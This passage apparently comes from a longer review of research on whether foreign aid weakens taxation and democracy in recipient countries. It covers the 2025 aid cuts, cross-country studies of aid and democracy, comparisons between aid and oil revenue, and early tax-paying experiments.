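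The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* examined the budgets of 18 countries that had received American aid worth at least 0.5 per cent of national income. Governments typically present these budgets in early June, so they had some months to react to the cuts. Twelve mentioned the cuts or a wider fall in donor support, but only Tanzania and Sierra Leone proposed to raise revenue in response. Tanzania increased taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications, gaming, and rail and air tickets, while Sierra Leone promised a broader tax base without naming any measures. None of the 18 took concrete steps to move money from lower priorities to health, where the cuts did much of their damage.

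In the Center for Global Development's *How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock*, Biniam Bedasso tracks 442 government actions, plans and statements from 54 countries in 2024 and 2025. He scored each event by how directly it concerned the aid cuts and by whether it involved words, a formal decision or new resources, then compared the two years. South Africa responded most strongly, quickly putting money into HIV services, while the most aid-dependent countries generally had the weakest responses. In a summary published under the same title, Bedasso (2026) adds that these governments often offered diplomatic or rhetorical signals but no extra money.

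The tracker measures more than taxation, since a loan agreement or a new partnership with China could also raise a country's score. It also relies on government websites and news media, which provide less information in many of the poorest countries. Comparing each country with its own previous year reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a government whose actions are rarely reported online will show little change in any year. Still, the pattern agrees with the budgets, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if needing money were enough to make governments tax.

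Evidence from 2026 shows governments making some effort to replace lost aid with revenue, but not much. In June, Aoyagi and colleagues reported on IMF surveys covering 28 African countries. Some governments were letting programmes lapse, many were cutting other spending, often public investment, others were borrowing more, and some were trying to raise more revenue. The IMF forecasts substantial revenue gains between 2025 and 2030. The Center for Global Development's *Revenue Optimism Won't Replace Lost Aid in Sub-Saharan Africa* argues that these forecasts are too optimistic, since many countries would have to increase revenue much faster than they did between 2015 and 2019. Past IMF forecasts for low-income countries in its lending programmes were also consistently too high.

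A year is long enough to reject the idea that cutting aid automatically produces new taxes, but too short to judge fiscal bargaining, which depends on governments building tax systems and on taxpayers learning what they can demand. Even a government that wants to tax more may need years to register taxpayers and train collectors. Governments could also be delaying new taxes because they fear how taxpayers will react. Kenya's government, which had dropped its Finance Bill because of protests a year earlier, counted on tourism and other service exports to soften the economic impact of the cuts.

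The lack of new taxes could also mean either that aid had never displaced taxes, so governments had none to restore when they lost it, or that years of aid had left tax offices too weak to respond. To find out which, researchers would need to follow tax ratios for five or ten years in countries that lost a lot of aid and in similar countries that lost little.

The kind of aid also matters, because many of the cancelled programmes had never been part of national budgets. When an American-funded clinic closed, its patients lost treatment, but the government's revenue did not fall. A government that feels little responsibility for such a clinic can let it close without raising a tax, especially if the patients have no way to punish it politically. Losing budget support would be a more direct test, because a government would then have to find the money for its own teachers and soldiers.

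Even if aid does not change how much tax a government collects, it can make taxes a smaller share of its funds. Clist accepts that this could cause gradual harm.

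## Does aid make governments less democratic?

If living on aid gradually weakens accountability, countries that receive a lot of aid should become less democratic than similar countries that receive little. Researchers have looked for this pattern in data from more than a hundred countries. Some found that aid seriously damages democracy, while others found that it makes no difference or helps a little. One team found that aid strengthens whatever kind of regime is already in power.

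### The finding that aid is a curse

The most alarming result comes from Djankov and colleagues, who related the five-year change in a country's democracy score to the aid predicted by its population, past income and strategic value to donors. They estimate that a country at the 75th percentile for aid, about the level of Bolivia, Chad, Haiti and Senegal, would lose 0.60 points on Polity's ten-point scale, or 0.95 points in another version of the equation. A country at the 25th percentile, where they place Chile and Malaysia, would lose only about a tenth of a point.

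Aid also had a negative effect on two measures used in place of Polity: the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, and a count of the decision-makers who must agree before a policy can change. The effect remained negative when the analysis covered only the years 1989–99, and when it covered only countries that were more democratic than average. Dropping the 5 per cent of observations with the most aid raised the estimated loss from 0.16 to 0.22 points for each percentage point of GDP received in aid, so a few extremely dependent countries cannot explain the result.

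Djankov and colleagues' estimate for the whole period from 1960 to 1999 is harder to believe. It implies that aid averaging just 1.9 per cent of GDP would take the average recipient from its initial level of democracy to none. Comoros received about 16 per cent of GDP, so the same calculation would put its score far below the minimum of zero. They acknowledge in a footnote that their method ignores this limit.

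### Can income and population serve as instruments?

Past income probably affects later democracy in ways other than through aid, which would make it a faulty instrument for aid. In a richer country, more people can read, travel and support an opposition party, whatever donors do.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that aid has no effect on democracy. Doubling a country's income reduces its aid by 2 percentage points of GDP, and it also raises the country's democracy score by 0.4 points for reasons unrelated to aid. A researcher who uses income as the only instrument divides the change in democracy by the change in aid:

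estimated effect of aid = 0.4 ÷ (−2) = −0.2

The researcher would conclude that each percentage point of aid lowers a country's democracy score by 0.2 points, even though aid had no effect. That estimate is about as large as the effects Djankov and colleagues reported.

Djankov and colleagues cite research showing that income no longer predicts democracy once researchers account for factors that affect both, but their main model doesn't account for those factors. If colonial rule left a country both poor and autocratic, for example, its income would still reflect that history. Researchers often address this with country fixed effects, which control for everything about a country that stays the same over time. The main model leaves them out, as Jones and Tarp (2015) point out in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?* A separate check that did remove fixed differences between countries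 still showed a negative effect of aid on democracy, but it used countries' own past values as instruments, a method that Jones and Tarp describe as controversial.

Djankov and colleagues also moved income and population into the main equation, one at a time, to test whether either directly affected democracy. Neither did, and the effect of aid stayed negative. But each test is reliable only if the remaining instruments don't directly affect democracy. With income in the main equation, for instance, the estimate depends on population and the markers of strategic interest. Population could affect democracy directly, because Djankov and colleagues mention evidence that more populous countries regulate more activities, which might influence their democratic institutions.

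Finally, they tested whether the different instruments gave consistent answers, and found that the instruments did. This is reassuring only if faulty instruments would bias the estimate in different directions. Poverty and location in sub-Saharan Africa could both be signs of a weak state, so they could bias the estimate in the same direction and still pass the test.

Later researchers have not found much better instruments. Jones and Tarp tried colonial history, life expectancy and population, but their own tests suggested that these predicted aid only weakly. In *Aid's impact on democracy* (2022), Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist built one instrument by multiplying the share of women in donors' parliaments by a measure of rainfall shocks in the recipient country. They reasoned that women tend to favour aid more than men do, and that a country needs more help when its rains fail.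 But drought also ruins harvests and can lead to civil conflict, and either could harm democracy without any change in aid. Jones and Tarp suspect that nobody may be able to find a really convincing instrument for aid, especially over short periods. If they are right, the studies that find benefits are no more reliable than the ones that find harm.

### Worse administration, but not necessarily less democracy

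The link that Bräutigam and Knack found between aid and worsening governance in Africa remained after they allowed for falling incomes and political violence. Some of their explanations do not involve taxes. In Ghana, senior officials each spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision visits. A donor-funded farming project in Kenya hired seven economists away from the civil service for $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government was paying about $250. In another country, a donor study recommended cutting the number of aid projects from 800 to 300 or 400, but three years later there were 2,000. Bräutigam and Knack still think that many African countries need more aid, delivered in a less damaging way.

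In another study published the same year, Stephen Knack found no effect of aid on democracy, as measured by changes in Freedom House ratings between 1975 and 2000. This may be because a government can lose its best economists to donors and still hold free elections. AidData, a research group that compiles data on aid projects, later repeated Knack's analysis with more data and a method better suited to the way Freedom House's experts build their scores. Its study *Perceptions Matter* found that aid had promoted democracy, but only slightly.

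Askarov and Doucouliagos (2015), in *Aid and institutions in transition economies*, found that aid helped formerly communist countries to democratise, particularly by strengthening limits on the executive and widening political participation. But it did not improve the overall quality of governance, and American aid seemed to make some aspects of it worse.

A meta-analysis of estimates from all regions found that the average effect of aid on democracy was zero or negative, except in Europe's transition economies. It also found that aid had a positive effect on governance during the Cold War and none afterwards. The governance result is hard to reconcile with the damage Bräutigam and Knack describe, because their findings come mostly from before the Cold War ended or just after it. That damage may have been specific to African states that began with few trained officials and had to deal with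 dozens of donors.

### Does aid strengthen whatever regime is in power?

An average effect near zero could hide opposite effects in different kinds of country. Dutta, Leeson and Williamson (2013) argue in *The Amplification Effect* that aid makes democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. In a democracy, courts and legislatures help ensure that the government spends aid as donors intended, while in a dictatorship, corrupt officials can take the money and use it to tighten their control.

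They studied 124 countries between 1960 and 2009, using a version of the Polity score that runs from −10 to 10, and they counted a country as a democracy if it scored above zero. Without most of its control variables, their equation is:

democracy score = β₀ + β₁ × aid × D + β₂ × aid + β₃ × previous score + ε

D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for a dictatorship, so an extra percentage point of aid changes the score by β₂ in a dictatorship and by β₁ + β₂ in a democracy. In one of the fullest versions of the model, β₂ is about −0.16 and β₁ is about 0.28. If aid rose by 9.2 per cent of national income, one standard deviation in the sample, a dictatorship's score would fall by about 1.5 points and a democracy's would rise by about 1.1.

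Dutta and colleagues describe these effects as roughly half a standard deviation for dictatorships and a full standard deviation for democracies. However, scores across their whole sample have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which makes both effects closer to a fifth of a standard deviation.

A more serious problem is that the equation has no separate term for being a democracy. If a democracy and a dictatorship had the same previous score and received no aid, the equation would predict the same current score for both. But democracies score higher by definition. To fit both groups from this shared starting point, the equation has to make the line for democracies slope upwards as aid increases and the line for dictatorships slope downwards. It would therefore tend to show an amplification effect even if aid had no effect.

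Dutta and colleagues also sort countries by the same score they are trying to explain. Suppose a dictatorship holds its first free elections for purely domestic reasons. It counts as a democracy in that same period, and the equation attributes part of its higher score to the aid it was receiving. Dutta and colleagues checked their results with several other methods, including instruments much like those of Djankov and colleagues, but none of these adds the missing term.

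Other studies support only part of their claim. Jones and Tarp found some signs that aid does more good where institutions are already better. But Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues found no evidence that aid for democracy strengthens autocratic rule, and Djankov and colleagues found that aid harmed the more democratic countries too. Djankov's team and Dutta's reached opposite conclusions about democracies, even though they used similar instruments that passed the standard tests. Passing those tests is evidently not enough to show that an estimate is right.

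### Small positive effects

Jones and Tarp studied 104 countries between 1983 and 2010. They combined five measures of political institutions: democracy, checks on political decisions, limits on the executive, freedom from political terror, and judicial independence. When aid rose by 1 per cent of GDP in one four-year period, institutions improved by about 2 per cent of a standard deviation in the next period.

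Institutions change slowly, so a small improvement in one period carries over into later ones. If 78 per cent of any improvement lasts into the next period, the total effect in the long run is:

long-run effect = short-run effect ÷ (1 − persistence) = 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 8 per cent of a standard deviation

This is still small. Even if aid rose permanently by 10 per cent of GDP, institutions would improve by less than one standard deviation.

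Jones and Tarp then separated governance aid, which supports public administration, civil society, human rights and conflict prevention, from aid for the economy and other purposes. Governance aid made up only about a tenth of all aid, but it had the clearest positive effect. They also split governance aid into a stable part, the average of the current and previous periods, and a volatile part, half the change between them. The stable part accounted for most of the benefit, with a long-run effect of 20 to 50 per cent of a standard deviation. Governments may take a donor's commitment to reform more seriously if the money keeps coming.

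But when Jones and Tarp looked at the five measures of political institutions separately, governance aid had no significant effect on democracy. Its most consistent effects were on checks on decisions and on political terror. Institutions also did not improve significantly more in the countries where total aid rose most between the beginning and end of the period. Jones and Tarp think this comparison discards too much information, but they do not claim to have proved that aid caused the improvements they found.

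Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues used data on 148 low- and middle-income countries from 1995 to 2018. They measured democracy with an index from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, which covers free expression, freedom of association, clean elections, the right to vote and whether officials are elected. This index comes closer to measuring accountability than many older ones, because citizens need information and fair elections to remove a bad government. Their main model allowed for the possibility that a country's level of democracy affects how much aid it later receives.

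They found the most consistent benefits from democracy aid, defined narrowly as support for civil society, elections, legislatures and parties, the media, and human rights. A 10 per cent increase in this aid raised a country's democracy score by about 0.14 points out of 100. Afghanistan received an average of $141 million of it between 2013 and 2018. By this estimate, an extra 10 per cent would have raised its score from 38.02 to 38.16, and doubling the aid would have added about one point.

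Even this small effect depends on the details of the model. When Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues added military spending and the level of democracy in neighbouring countries, the estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant in other versions of the model. Total aid had no clear effect in the main model. Aid for free expression and freedom of association seemed to help in those areas, but aid for elections did not clearly make them fairer. Democracy aid also did more for countries that were already becoming more democratic than for those where democracy was declining.

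Other research on democracy aid has broadly similar findings. A V-Dem policy brief cites a study of 126 countries in which the European Union's democracy projects raised scores on the same index. It also cites a systematic review that found democracy aid more likely than general development aid to help.

But these benefits are not evidence against the theory of fiscal bargaining, because very little democracy aid goes into government budgets. About 74 per cent of it pays for projects and only 2 per cent is budget support, according to Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues. Donors have tended to deliver it through organisations outside the state. A grant to a newspaper may help citizens learn what their rulers do, but it gives those rulers no money to replace taxes.

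### Why the studies disagree

Differences in countries, years and measures account for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Effect of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djankov and colleagues | 108 countries, 1960–99 | Polity democracy score | Negative |
| Bräutigam and Knack | African countries, 1982–97 | Quality of governance | Negative |
| Knack | Aid recipients, 1975–2000 | Freedom House ratings | None |
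| Dutta and colleagues | 124 countries, 1960–2009 | Polity, from −10 to 10 | Positive in democracies, negative in dictatorships |
| Jones and Tarp | 104 countries, 1983–2010 | Average of five measures | Small and positive, mainly from governance aid |
| Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues | 148 countries, 1995–2018 | V-Dem electoral democracy | Small and positive for democracy aid, unclear for total aid |

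In the 1960s, donors expanded aid while many newly independent African countries were becoming one-party states. A study that begins in 1960 can therefore find a link between aid and lost democracy even if neither caused the other. By the 1990s, the Cold War was over and many of these countries were holding competitive elections. Jones and Tarp found that the positive link between aid and institutions was firmer from the mid-1990s onwards. But the choice of period doesn't fully explain the negative findings, since Djankov and colleagues also found that aid harmed democracy when they looked only at 1989–99.

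Results vary with the democracy index used. In the meta-analysis, studies that used Polity found more negative effects than studies that used Freedom House, even though the two indices' scores are closely correlated (0.88 in Djankov and colleagues' data).

The hardest problem is still that donors choose whom to fund. Aid will seem to harm democracy if donors give most where democracy is in trouble, but to promote it if they reward countries for holding elections. Many researchers compare democracy today with aid in an earlier period, because later events cannot have caused earlier aid. But Jones and Tarp point out that a donor with inside knowledge might foresee that a country is about to reform and send money beforehand. They added each country's own trend to their model to allow for this, and the positive link between aid and democracy mostly remained.

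No estimate for total aid, positive or negative, holds up across all these choices. The studies mostly support the more modest claim that aid seldom decides whether a country becomes or remains a democracy. Dutta and colleagues conclude that aid does not turn dictatorships into democracies or democracies into dictatorships. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues think democracy aid alone is very unlikely to start a transition in an autocracy. The main exception is Djankov and colleagues' long-run estimate, which implies impossible democracy scores. Democracy aid probably helps a little in countries that are already democratising, but the evidence that it helps under dictatorships is weaker.

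### What the averages leave out

Most of these countries depend on aid less than the theory requires. Jones and Tarp (2015) note in *Does foreign aid undermine political institutions?* that the economist Angus Deaton believes aid undermines political institutions only where it is very large relative to the government's budget. To find out whether aid does serious harm in the twenty most dependent countries, researchers would need to study them separately, but with so few countries, one coup or democratic transition could change the answer.

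We also learn little from these studies about budget support, the form of aid that most directly replaces taxes. Jones and Tarp put it in a residual category with humanitarian relief, debt relief and social programmes. This category had a small positive effect in some versions of their model. They think this could be because budget support often comes with conditions on governance, but it could just as well be because spending on schools and training helps.

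*Democratization and Regional Development Banks* (2026) still describes aid's role in spreading democratic values as inconclusive.

The aid cuts of 2025 may eventually provide better evidence, because they began with decisions in donor countries. The United States has almost stopped funding democracy aid, according to *International Democracy Aid 30 Years Later* (2025). In surveys for IFES's *When Aid Fades*, nearly 300 organisations that work on democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding described the effects of the cuts. The report warns of greater risks to democratic institutions and to people's freedom to organise. These organisations know the work well, but many have a financial interest in the findings.

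As with taxes, a fairer test would be whether democracy scores fall further in the countries that lost most of this aid than in similar countries. If they did, we would have good reason to think democracy aid had been helping, but we would still know little about the effect of budget support.

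## Is aid like oil?

If aid and oil have the same political effects, the large literature on oil could fill some of the gaps in the evidence on aid. But researchers disagree about oil's effects too, partly because oil did not always make governments rich.

### What oil does to democracy

Michael Ross applied the theory of the rentier state beyond the Middle East in a 2001 article, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* As Smith and Waldner recount, Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil had lower democracy scores. He measured reliance by fuel exports as a share of GDP, which shows oil's importance to an economy but not how much of the money reaches the government.

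Oil countries may also have been autocratic for reasons that predate oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. They found no evidence that oil held back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the effect of oil had changed during those two centuries. In 1949 only four countries produced oil worth at least $100 per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized these companies' assets or made the companies accept worse terms. By one estimate, these seizures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

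Rates of democratization fit this history. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross took Haber and Menaldo's model, allowed the effect of oil to change in the early 1980s, and found that oil held back democracy after that date.

Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and thought resource wealth might have harmed democracy in only eight. Most of the 53 had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross object that this is like testing a drug without a control group. Countries without oil became more democratic much faster, so oil may have held the producers back even while their democracy scores were rising.

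The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on when the change began. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross also accept that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, because the data on it are poor. But the political scientist Ranjit Lall later used statistical methods to fill in missing data and also found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalisations.

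Smith and Waldner still doubt that oil has this effect everywhere. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner argue that the harm is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

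### Measuring revenue instead of oil

Most of these studies measure oil production or exports, although the theory is about government revenue. Prichard and colleagues measured revenue itself, in about 155 countries between 1990 and 2010. They treated everything that governments took from oil and mining as non-tax revenue, even when the law called it a tax, and then calculated:

tax share = taxes ÷ (taxes + non-tax revenue)

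The tax share averaged less than 60 per cent in 29 countries. Even by a generous definition, only three of these countries were democracies on average over the period: Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela.

In one set of regressions, a 10-percentage-point higher share of tax in government revenue was associated with a democracy score about 1.6 points higher, out of 100, the next year. The estimated long-run effect is larger but much less certain. Taxes supplied 91 per cent of government revenue in Senegal and 22 per cent in Nigeria. A country that moved from Senegal's share to Nigeria's would eventually lose about 80 points on the democracy score according to one method and about 14 according to another.

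Prichard and colleagues then separated the two kinds of revenue. Higher non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy in most of their models. Taxes had a positive effect in some models, no clear effect in others and a negative effect in a few. They attribute these mixed results to the more complicated way taxation is thought to affect democracy. A government may collect more because it has struck a bargain with taxpayers or because it has become better at forcing them to pay. Democracy also seems to raise tax revenue, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Their evidence that non-tax revenue harms democracy is therefore stronger than their evidence that taxation helps it.

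We can't apply these results directly to aid, because Prichard and colleagues left aid grants out of non-tax revenue. They often could not tell which grants had gone through the government's budget, and they thought aid gave governments different incentives. As a result, Burkina Faso, often cited as an example of aid dependence, is their example of a government that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes. If aid worked like oil, counting such governments as tax-funded would make outside income look less harmful than it is.

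### Do established democracies escape the harm?

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and found that income from oil and minerals helps autocracies survive but has no appreciable effect on the survival of democracies. Suppose an autocracy like Egypt, where this income is about 5 per cent of GDP, has a 5 per cent chance of being a democracy the next year. If its dependence doubled, the chance would fall to 3.8 per cent. In a much more dependent autocracy like Saudi Arabia, it would fall to about 1.4 per cent.

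Prichard and colleagues found a similar pattern. An autocracy with non-tax revenue worth 2 per cent of GDP has about a 4.2 per cent chance of becoming democratic in a given year, compared with 0.4 per cent if that revenue is worth 20 per cent of GDP. If those yearly chances stayed the same, the chance of becoming democratic within ten years would be about 35 per cent for the first and 4 per cent for the second.

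Wiens and colleagues suggest that democracies such as Norway and Canada escaped the resource curse because their citizens could already monitor the government when large oil revenues arrived. But every country where resource income averaged at least a quarter of GDP had an autocratic government. These democracies are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to one that came to depend on oil that heavily.

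Other research suggests that democracies are not entirely safe. In Prichard and colleagues' estimates, a democracy that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes has less than a 1 per cent chance of becoming an autocracy in a given year, while one that gets 20 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance, though the second figure is imprecise. Smith and Waldner describe a study by Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon that linked resource dependence to democratic backsliding in Africa between 1994 and 1998. Smith and Waldner also cite research on American states, where more income from oil and coal went with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Those states remained democracies, but voters had less chance of removing an incumbent. A study that only records whether a country is a democracy would miss this loss of accountability.

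The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, by contrast, argued that oil helped end military rule in Venezuela and then kept its democracy stable for decades.

### The case for treating aid and oil alike

Morrison, a political scientist, went further in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009), arguing that all government income from sources other than taxes has similar effects. The argument starts from the idea that regimes fall because of conflicts over redistribution. The rich may overthrow a democracy that taxes them heavily, and the poor may rebel against a dictatorship that gives them too little. Nontax revenue lets a democracy tax the rich less and a dictatorship spend more on the poor, so both should last longer. Morrison found evidence for all of these effects.

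The claim that oil and aid stabilise whatever regime is in power differs from the usual rentier-state argument, because it implies that they protect democracies as well as dictatorships. Prichard and colleagues rejected this claim for natural resources in the 2018 version of their study, concluding that the effect of resources is anti-democratic and not merely stabilising.

In 2010 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested part of their selectorate theory. They concluded that "free resources", such as oil revenue and aid, help leaders with small winning coalitions stay in office and survive revolutionary threats. In 2012 Faisal Ahmed similarly argued that autocratic governments could use aid and remittances, the money that migrants send home, to finance patronage and so remain in power longer.

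These arguments all treat aid as money that a government can spend as it likes. That is roughly true of budget support, but a donor can also pay for a vaccination campaign that the government would never have funded.

### A donor that can choose how to pay

Bermeo (2016), in *Aid is Not Oil*, built a model in which the donor decides how fungible its aid will be. A democratic donor wants a favour from a non-democratic government, such as a vote at the United Nations. It can pay with fungible aid (F), with non-fungible aid (N), or with both. The government prefers fungible aid, so the donor can buy the favour with less of it. But the government may use that money to resist democracy, which the donor dislikes. The deal is worthwhile for the donor if:

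value of the favour ≥ what the donor gives up by spending F + N elsewhere + β × F

Here β measures how much the donor minds the political harm from each unit of fungible aid. If the donor uses both kinds of aid, the cheapest mix satisfies:

recipient's gain from one more unit of F ÷ its gain from one more unit of N = 1 + β ÷ c

where c is what the donor gives up by spending one more unit on aid. If the left side is larger, the donor saves by switching towards fungible aid, and if it is smaller, by switching towards non-fungible aid.

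For example, suppose a government will grant a favour for either $2 million of fungible aid or $3 million of non-fungible aid, and that c is 1. Fungible aid costs the donor 2 × (1 + β), and non-fungible aid costs 3. The donor prefers fungible aid if β is below 0.5 and non-fungible aid if β is above 0.5.

Bermeo argues that the end of the Cold War changed this calculation in two ways. Democratic donors came to care more about democracy, which raised β. They also needed less help from most governments, so they stopped paying for the most expensive favours, which had required the most fungible aid. During the Cold War, Mobutu Sese Seko's government in Zaire received hundreds of millions of dollars a year for supporting the fight against communists in Angola, and donors had little reason to think he was spending it on schools or vaccines.

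Some governments remained strategically important, and donors wanted favours from them that took more aid to buy. The model assumes that a government's gain from extra projects shrinks faster than its gain from extra cash. If the choice in the example became $2 million of fungible aid or $6 million of non-fungible aid, the donor would prefer fungible aid until β reached 2. The model therefore predicts that aid will still help these governments resist democracy.

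It also predicts that oil will not follow the same pattern, because nobody outside the country decides how the government can spend oil revenue.

### Did the effect of aid change after the Cold War?

Bermeo tested these predictions on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010. She looked for rises of at least three points in a single year on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Such rises occurred in between 4 and 5 per cent of observations both during and after the Cold War. She compared each rise with aid and oil revenue per person two years earlier, counting only aid from democratic donors.

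The table converts her estimates into the approximate change in the odds of such a rise when aid or oil revenue per person doubles.

| Income | Cold War (to 1990) | After the Cold War (1993–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, average recipient | 15% lower | 13% higher, but not statistically significant |
| Oil revenue | 5% lower, but not statistically significant | 9% lower |
| Aid, five largest recipients of US military aid | 47% lower, but not significantly different from other recipients | 73% lower |

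The effect of aid changed significantly between the two periods, but the effect of oil did not. After the Cold War, the two effects also differed significantly from each other. After 2001, more aid was associated with more movement towards democracy, though Bermeo does not claim that aid caused it.

The dramatic figure for strategically important countries rests on five countries a year for 18 years, or at most 90 observations. Iraq, Afghanistan, Egypt and Pakistan have unusual politics for many reasons besides aid. The result still held when Bermeo used the ten largest recipients of military aid instead of the top five.

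The contrast with oil is also less sharp than the title *Aid is Not Oil* suggests. When Bermeo added country fixed effects, the change in the effect of aid remained, but oil had a significant effect in only one of four models. She thinks this is because oil revenue differs more between countries than within one country over time. Her sample also leaves out countries that oil has made too rich to receive aid, so she warns against using it to settle the wider debate about oil.

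A bigger limitation is that Bermeo never measures how fungible the aid was, but infers it from the difference between aid and oil. Donors could instead have made aid less harmful by attaching political conditions. That explanation fits work by Erasmus Kersting and Christopher Kilby, who also found that the effect of aid depends on a recipient's strategic importance. The model also covers only what a ruler can do with the money, not whether lightly taxed citizens demand less.

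### Three earlier studies, reanalysed

Bermeo also reanalyzed the data from the studies that had treated aid like other outside income. When she divided Morrison's data by period, grants reduced the chance of a regime change before 1989 but had no significant effect after 1991. Revenue from state-owned companies, which Morrison used as a proxy for oil revenue, had a significant effect only after 1991. Morrison's data were also a poor measure of aid, because they included grants to rich countries and left out aid in kind. Missing data had removed about two-thirds of the possible observations.

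Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results did not support their conclusion about aid. They found that oil reduced a leader's risk of losing office, but the estimate for aid was much smaller and had a p-value of 0.87. If aid had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero 87 per cent of the time. They also found that when protest movements grew in countries with small winning coalitions, oil made the coalition more likely to shrink. The estimate for aid had the opposite sign and was not statistically significant.

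Ahmed had combined aid and remittances into one measure because a test found no significant difference between their effects. But neither had a significant effect in that model, and failing to find a difference between two imprecise estimates does not show that the effects are the same. Ahmed's index of autocracy also badly distorted the Polity scale, counting a one-point change at the autocratic end more than 200 times as much as one at the democratic end. After correcting this and some timing problems, Bermeo found no significant sign that aid kept autocratic governments in office in either period.

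These corrections remove much of the evidence that aid and oil work alike, but they don't prove that aid is harmless. Bermeo's estimate for the years after the Cold War is too imprecise to rule out a small negative effect. Djankov and colleagues also found that aid harmed democracy even in 1989–99, and Bermeo could not obtain their data.

### What separates aid from oil

In his 2006 article *Is Aid Oil?*, the economist Paul Collier pointed out that aid comes from outsiders who often choose its purpose and monitor how governments spend it. In 2014 Ceren Altincekic and David Bearce argued that aid should not harm democracy as oil does, because it is less fungible, more conditional and less constant. Together with Bermeo's work, these arguments suggest four main differences between aid and oil.

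| Property | Foreign aid | Oil revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's wishes | Donors may want favours, reforms or better services | Buyers mainly want oil |
| Fungibility | Depends on what the donor funds and how | High once the money reaches the government |
| Reliability | Donors can cut it suddenly for their own reasons | Prices swing, but governments can save or borrow to smooth spending |
| Who can stop the flow | The donor | Usually only the government, until the oil runs out |

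A payer with its own aims protects citizens only if it wants them to have more say. Cold War donors often wanted loyalty instead, and some donors today are autocracies. In *Aid is not oil*, a Brookings commentary summarising her research, Bermeo reports that between 1992 and 2007 aid from authoritarian donors was associated with less democratisation, and aid from democratic donors with more. She warns that growing aid from China and oil-rich autocracies could slow democratic change.

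Donors can partly control how fungible their aid is. Britain, for instance, put money for Kenyan schools in a separate bank account because it thought that giving the money to the government was too risky. A separate account makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop a government from cutting its own school budget. Collier suggested that some governments would have spent little or nothing on development even without aid, so aid projects free up little of their money. If so, aid is least fungible where governments do the least for their citizens.

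Unpredictable aid is less useful to a ruler who wants to promise supporters long-term jobs. It is also less useful for hiring teachers and nurses, so donors can't simply make aid safer by making it less predictable.

Who has the power to cut off the money can also change. Oil became more harmful when control of the revenue passed from foreign companies to rulers, and aid seems to have become less harmful when donors no longer needed to give rulers so much control over it. The political effect of outside income may therefore depend less on whether it comes from oil or aid than on how freely a ruler can spend it.

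Oil revenue eventually declines, which offers a test of what happens when rulers lose it. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracked 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Political upheaval can reduce oil production, so causation could run the other way, but before the peak these countries had been following trends similar to those in the other countries.

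Losing aid might not have the same result as losing oil, since oil fields usually decline over many years while donors can withdraw within months. Donors often cut aid because of a coup or a stolen election, so a cut may follow a loss of democracy without having caused it.

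## Do citizens and voters treat aid money differently from tax money?

The theory of fiscal bargaining assumes that people watch their own taxes more closely than other public money. Comparisons between countries cannot show whether they do, because citizens of an aid-dependent state may keep quiet for other reasons, such as fear of the police. Political scientists have therefore run experiments in which people are randomly assigned to pay a tax or not, or to hear about taxes, oil revenue or aid. They then compare how willing each group is to check on the government or punish it.

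### Experiments in which people pay a tax

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) reports an early test with 1,863 people in the district of Blora, Indonesia, run as part of a public awareness campaign. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) describes the campaign at more length. Some participants simulated paying a tax, while others considered a windfall, the usual term in these experiments for outside income. Paler then measured how willing they were to monitor the government, take part in politics and turn against incumbents.

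People who had paid the tax were more motivated to monitor and punish the government, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability*. The differences were small, between 1 and 5 percentage points. Other researchers reran Paler's analysis on the same data and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's entry on *Keeping the Public Purse*. This checks the calculations but doesn't show whether a new experiment would give the same result.

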